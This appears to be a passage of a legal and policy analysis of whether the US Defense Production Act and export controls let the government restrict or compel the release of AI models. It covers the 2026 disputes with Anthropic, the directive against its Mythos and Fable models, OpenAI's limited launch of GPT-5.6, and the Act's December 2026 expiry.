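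They nevertheless advise policymakers to assume strong protection, because a court might well protect the development of models or the text that people use them to produce. On that assumption, they treat limits on open release as prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before publication. They say a licensing system can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify each refusal. To justify an outright ban, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test they take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

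An order against this company would look more like an outright ban. Title I sets no standard for which models are safe to publish and no deadline for deciding. The government's closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a district court stopped a magazine from printing a supposed recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

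The test results would help the government considerably because they are evidence of a specific danger. Mark and Scher also point to a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations planned an imminent attack on the United States. A court might therefore uphold a narrow ban against a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it agreed that weights are not speech. But the Act would still not authorise the ban. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could restrict the publication of weights.

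### The threat against Anthropic

When the government threatened Anthropic in February 2026, it wanted to make the company supply a model, not to stop it from releasing one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the dispute in its ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

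Rozenshtein, writing the day after the threat, distinguished a demand for new terms from a demand for a new product. If the government wanted the same Claude under a contract without the two restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the words "upon such conditions" in the allocations clause would support that argument. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the clause arguably favoured the government.

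A version of Claude retrained without its safeguards would look much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government demand that Anthropic make one. Requiring the retraining would also raise the question of whether the government was forcing the company to express values it rejected.

The government never carried out the threat, so no court settled these questions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act. On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court observed that using the Act would have treated the company as essential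 to national security, not as a threat to it.

The dispute continued over a separate designation, which a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend in April (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In early September, a Pentagon official said the company was still designated (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

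The threat shows that senior officials were willing to claim that Title I covers AI models, but it is weak evidence that Title I lets them forbid a release. Hegseth wanted a company to supply more than it was willing to sell, and the power to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts is at least about compelling supply. A president trying to stop a release would want the company to supply less. Only the allocations clause is relevant to both cases. If a court held that the clause's phrase "upon such conditions" lets the government rewrite a company's terms of supply, government lawyers would surely cite that ruling to justify controlling who else could have the model.

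A weak legal claim can still delay a release. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order carries the same fine and prison term as refusing to answer under section 705. Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which can take only days. A company ordered not to publish a model would probably do the same. But wrongly keeping that order in force would cause a delay of some weeks, while wrongly suspending it would let the company publish weights that nobody could recall. A cautious judge might well keep the order in force until the court had decided the case.

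## What did the revocation end, and what has the government used since?

President Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty but did not change the Defense Production Act. His administration has kept using the Act to increase supplies of minerals and energy. When it wanted to cut off access to two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

### The end of the reporting duty

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. It criticised Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate, but gave no separate reason for cancelling the AI order. Trump gave a reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI official policy and described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. Republican critics had argued that the Act gave Biden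 no power to demand the reports, but neither of Trump's orders made that argument.

Executive Order 14179 also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. BIS never finalised its proposed rule on quarterly reports, so there was no quarterly reporting duty for Trump to cancel.

Commerce already held companies' answers to its January 2024 survey, and neither order required it to return or destroy them. The Act's confidentiality rule does not depend on Biden's order, so an official who wilfully disclosed those answers would still risk a fine and prison.

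Trump could not revoke the power to demand information, because Congress gave it to the president by statute. He also left in place Executive Order 13603, the standing order that lets Commerce use section 705 to study industries. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore probably send AI companies a new survey without a new executive order on AI. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, BIS and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back industrial 3D printing in defense supply, according to Newsroom America.

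The administration has also spent heavily under Title III. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department used it in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The department requested about $30.4 billion for work under the Act in fiscal year 2027.

### When the Act expires

Most of the Act expires on Friday 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, and Congress had not done so by 7 December.

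The Act's main powers lapsed for about six weeks when Congress, during a government shutdown, missed the 30 September 2025 deadline to renew them. The Congressional Research Service counts at least one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November 2025 revived the Act until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). Congress then put a longer extension, to 30 September 2026, in its annual defense bill (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins*, 2025).

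The current date comes from another temporary funding law. Section 2004 of the bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 90–6, the House passed it 370–48, and it became law on 2 September.

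Congress could also renew the Act for much longer. In July the House attached an extension through 2031 to its new defense bill (Breaking Defense, 2026, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*). As of 7 December, Senate leaders were preparing a year-end package that might include the defense bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Another short extension is also possible. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described talks about temporary funding into February or March, and the last temporary funding law also extended the Act.

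Four provisions never expire:

- section 104, which bars wage and price controls that Congress has not authorised;
- section 707, which protects people who obey orders under the Act from liability;
- section 708, on voluntary agreements;
- section 721, on foreign takeovers.

A lapse would therefore leave the government with section 708, the Act's firmest legal basis for holding models back, but without Title I.

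The effect of the expiry on section 705 is less clear. The expiry clause ends all of Title VII except sections 707, 708 and 721, but section 705 lets the president demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that this specific wording prevails over the general expiry date. Even if that argument succeeded, the government could demand only what it needed to enforce or administer the Act, and after a lapse it would have much less to administer. It could more easily justify finishing an old inquiry than starting a new one on AI.

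### What the House bill would change

The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) by 41 votes to none on 15 April. In June, members filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) to add a similar rewrite of the Act to the defense bill.

H.R. 7688 would let the government use Title I only after the president declares a national emergency or natural disaster, or the health secretary determines that there is a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict a power that presidents can now use at their discretion. The bill would do little to restrain a determined president, though, because the president decides whether to declare a national emergency. But declaring one would not show that "allocate" can mean "forbid".

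The bill would not require an emergency for demands for information under section 705. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing such a demand from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also stop the government from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information.

A new subcommittee on emerging technology might matter more for AI. It would sit under the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency body that reports on the use of Title I, and would study how new technologies affect activities essential to national defense. The bill lists AI among the fields it must consider. The subcommittee would have no power to restrict a model. But its work could help BIS answer the objection that Biden's questions about dangerous capabilities served no programme under the Act, because the Act would then require the study of AI's effects.

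### A voluntary review

The government became more interested in controlling releases after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and let only the government and a few dozen companies test it.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models before release. The government can then take up to 30 days to study their cyber abilities and other national security risks. The order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models.

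Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic gave the government an early look at Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use, and then released it. A few days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the two models, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

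Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans.

Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

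The strength of this legal basis depends on what Commerce was controlling. The case is clearest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. But people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so controlling them would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

Commerce could also have treated some of the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers a model's instructions for building such a tool. It does not cover most of what people ask a model for, so Commerce would have had to argue that only a complete cutoff could keep the dangerous answers from foreigners.

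The third possibility is that Commerce treated any foreigner's use of the model as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted existing law was enough. The directive's legal basis was therefore weakest for its main practical effect, cutting off ordinary users.

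Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did go to court, alleging that losing access had significantly harmed its business. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort users that way, a similar order might not cut off Americans.

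### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

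The government does not appear to have ordered OpenAI to do anything. It made a request, and OpenAI agreed.

### Security measure or licensing system?

Supporters of the June directive saw it as a response to a specific danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, identified in press reports as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

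Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, saying the tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards that revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had threatened Anthropic in February, celebrated the controls.

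The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it argues that the secret framework, the directive and the staged launch of GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It warns that officials could use this system to favour one company or political party over another. HSF Kramer also doubts that companies can safely decline the review when the government might impose export controls at the last minute.

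Both readings could be true. The government may have had a good reason to act against Fable and still have taught every other developer to ask before releasing a model. OpenAI's launch is the best evidence for the licensing reading, because the company changed its plans without a legal order and waited for approval. But two launches in one month are too few to establish a system. Taking part in the review also did not guarantee permission, since Anthropic had shown Fable to the government before releasing it. Under a proper licensing system, Anthropic would at least have known what standard it had to meet and how to appeal.

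Rozenshtein calls the directive "standardless" and says Congress should write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

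### Why this would not work for open weights

Anthropic could obey the directive within hours because both models ran on servers it controlled. A company that has published its model's weights can take down its own copy, but other people can keep running and sharing theirs.

The Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to software and technology that someone has already published, and posting a file on a public website without restrictions counts as publishing it. Once a company has posted its weights this way, foreigners can generally download them without a licence, and others can pass them on.

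Weights that a company has not yet posted are still subject to the regulations. BIS could send the company an "is informed" letter and argue that posting the weights would export them to the whole world. The company would answer that posting the weights publishes them and so makes them exempt. The company probably has the better argument under the current rules.

BIS could change those rules. They already control some published files, including certain encryption software and computer files for 3D-printing guns, and BIS could try to add the weights of dangerous models. But the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put only the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration later rescinded the whole rule. A new rule that required a licence before publication would face the same First Amendment objections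 to prior restraint as a ban under the Defense Production Act.

### Trump's claim that existing powers are enough

In a post on 14 September 2026, Trump rejected calls from AI executives for more government oversight, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

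Four days later, Phillips (2026) reported in the Fox News article *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump says the government can already control AI threats with the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws. That wording is the reporter's paraphrase, so Trump may not have named the Act himself. Phillips also reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested such Cold War tools against the most advanced models. Trump's own example does not show that the Act is enough, because his administration threatened Anthropic with the Act in February but used export controls to cut off the company's models in June.
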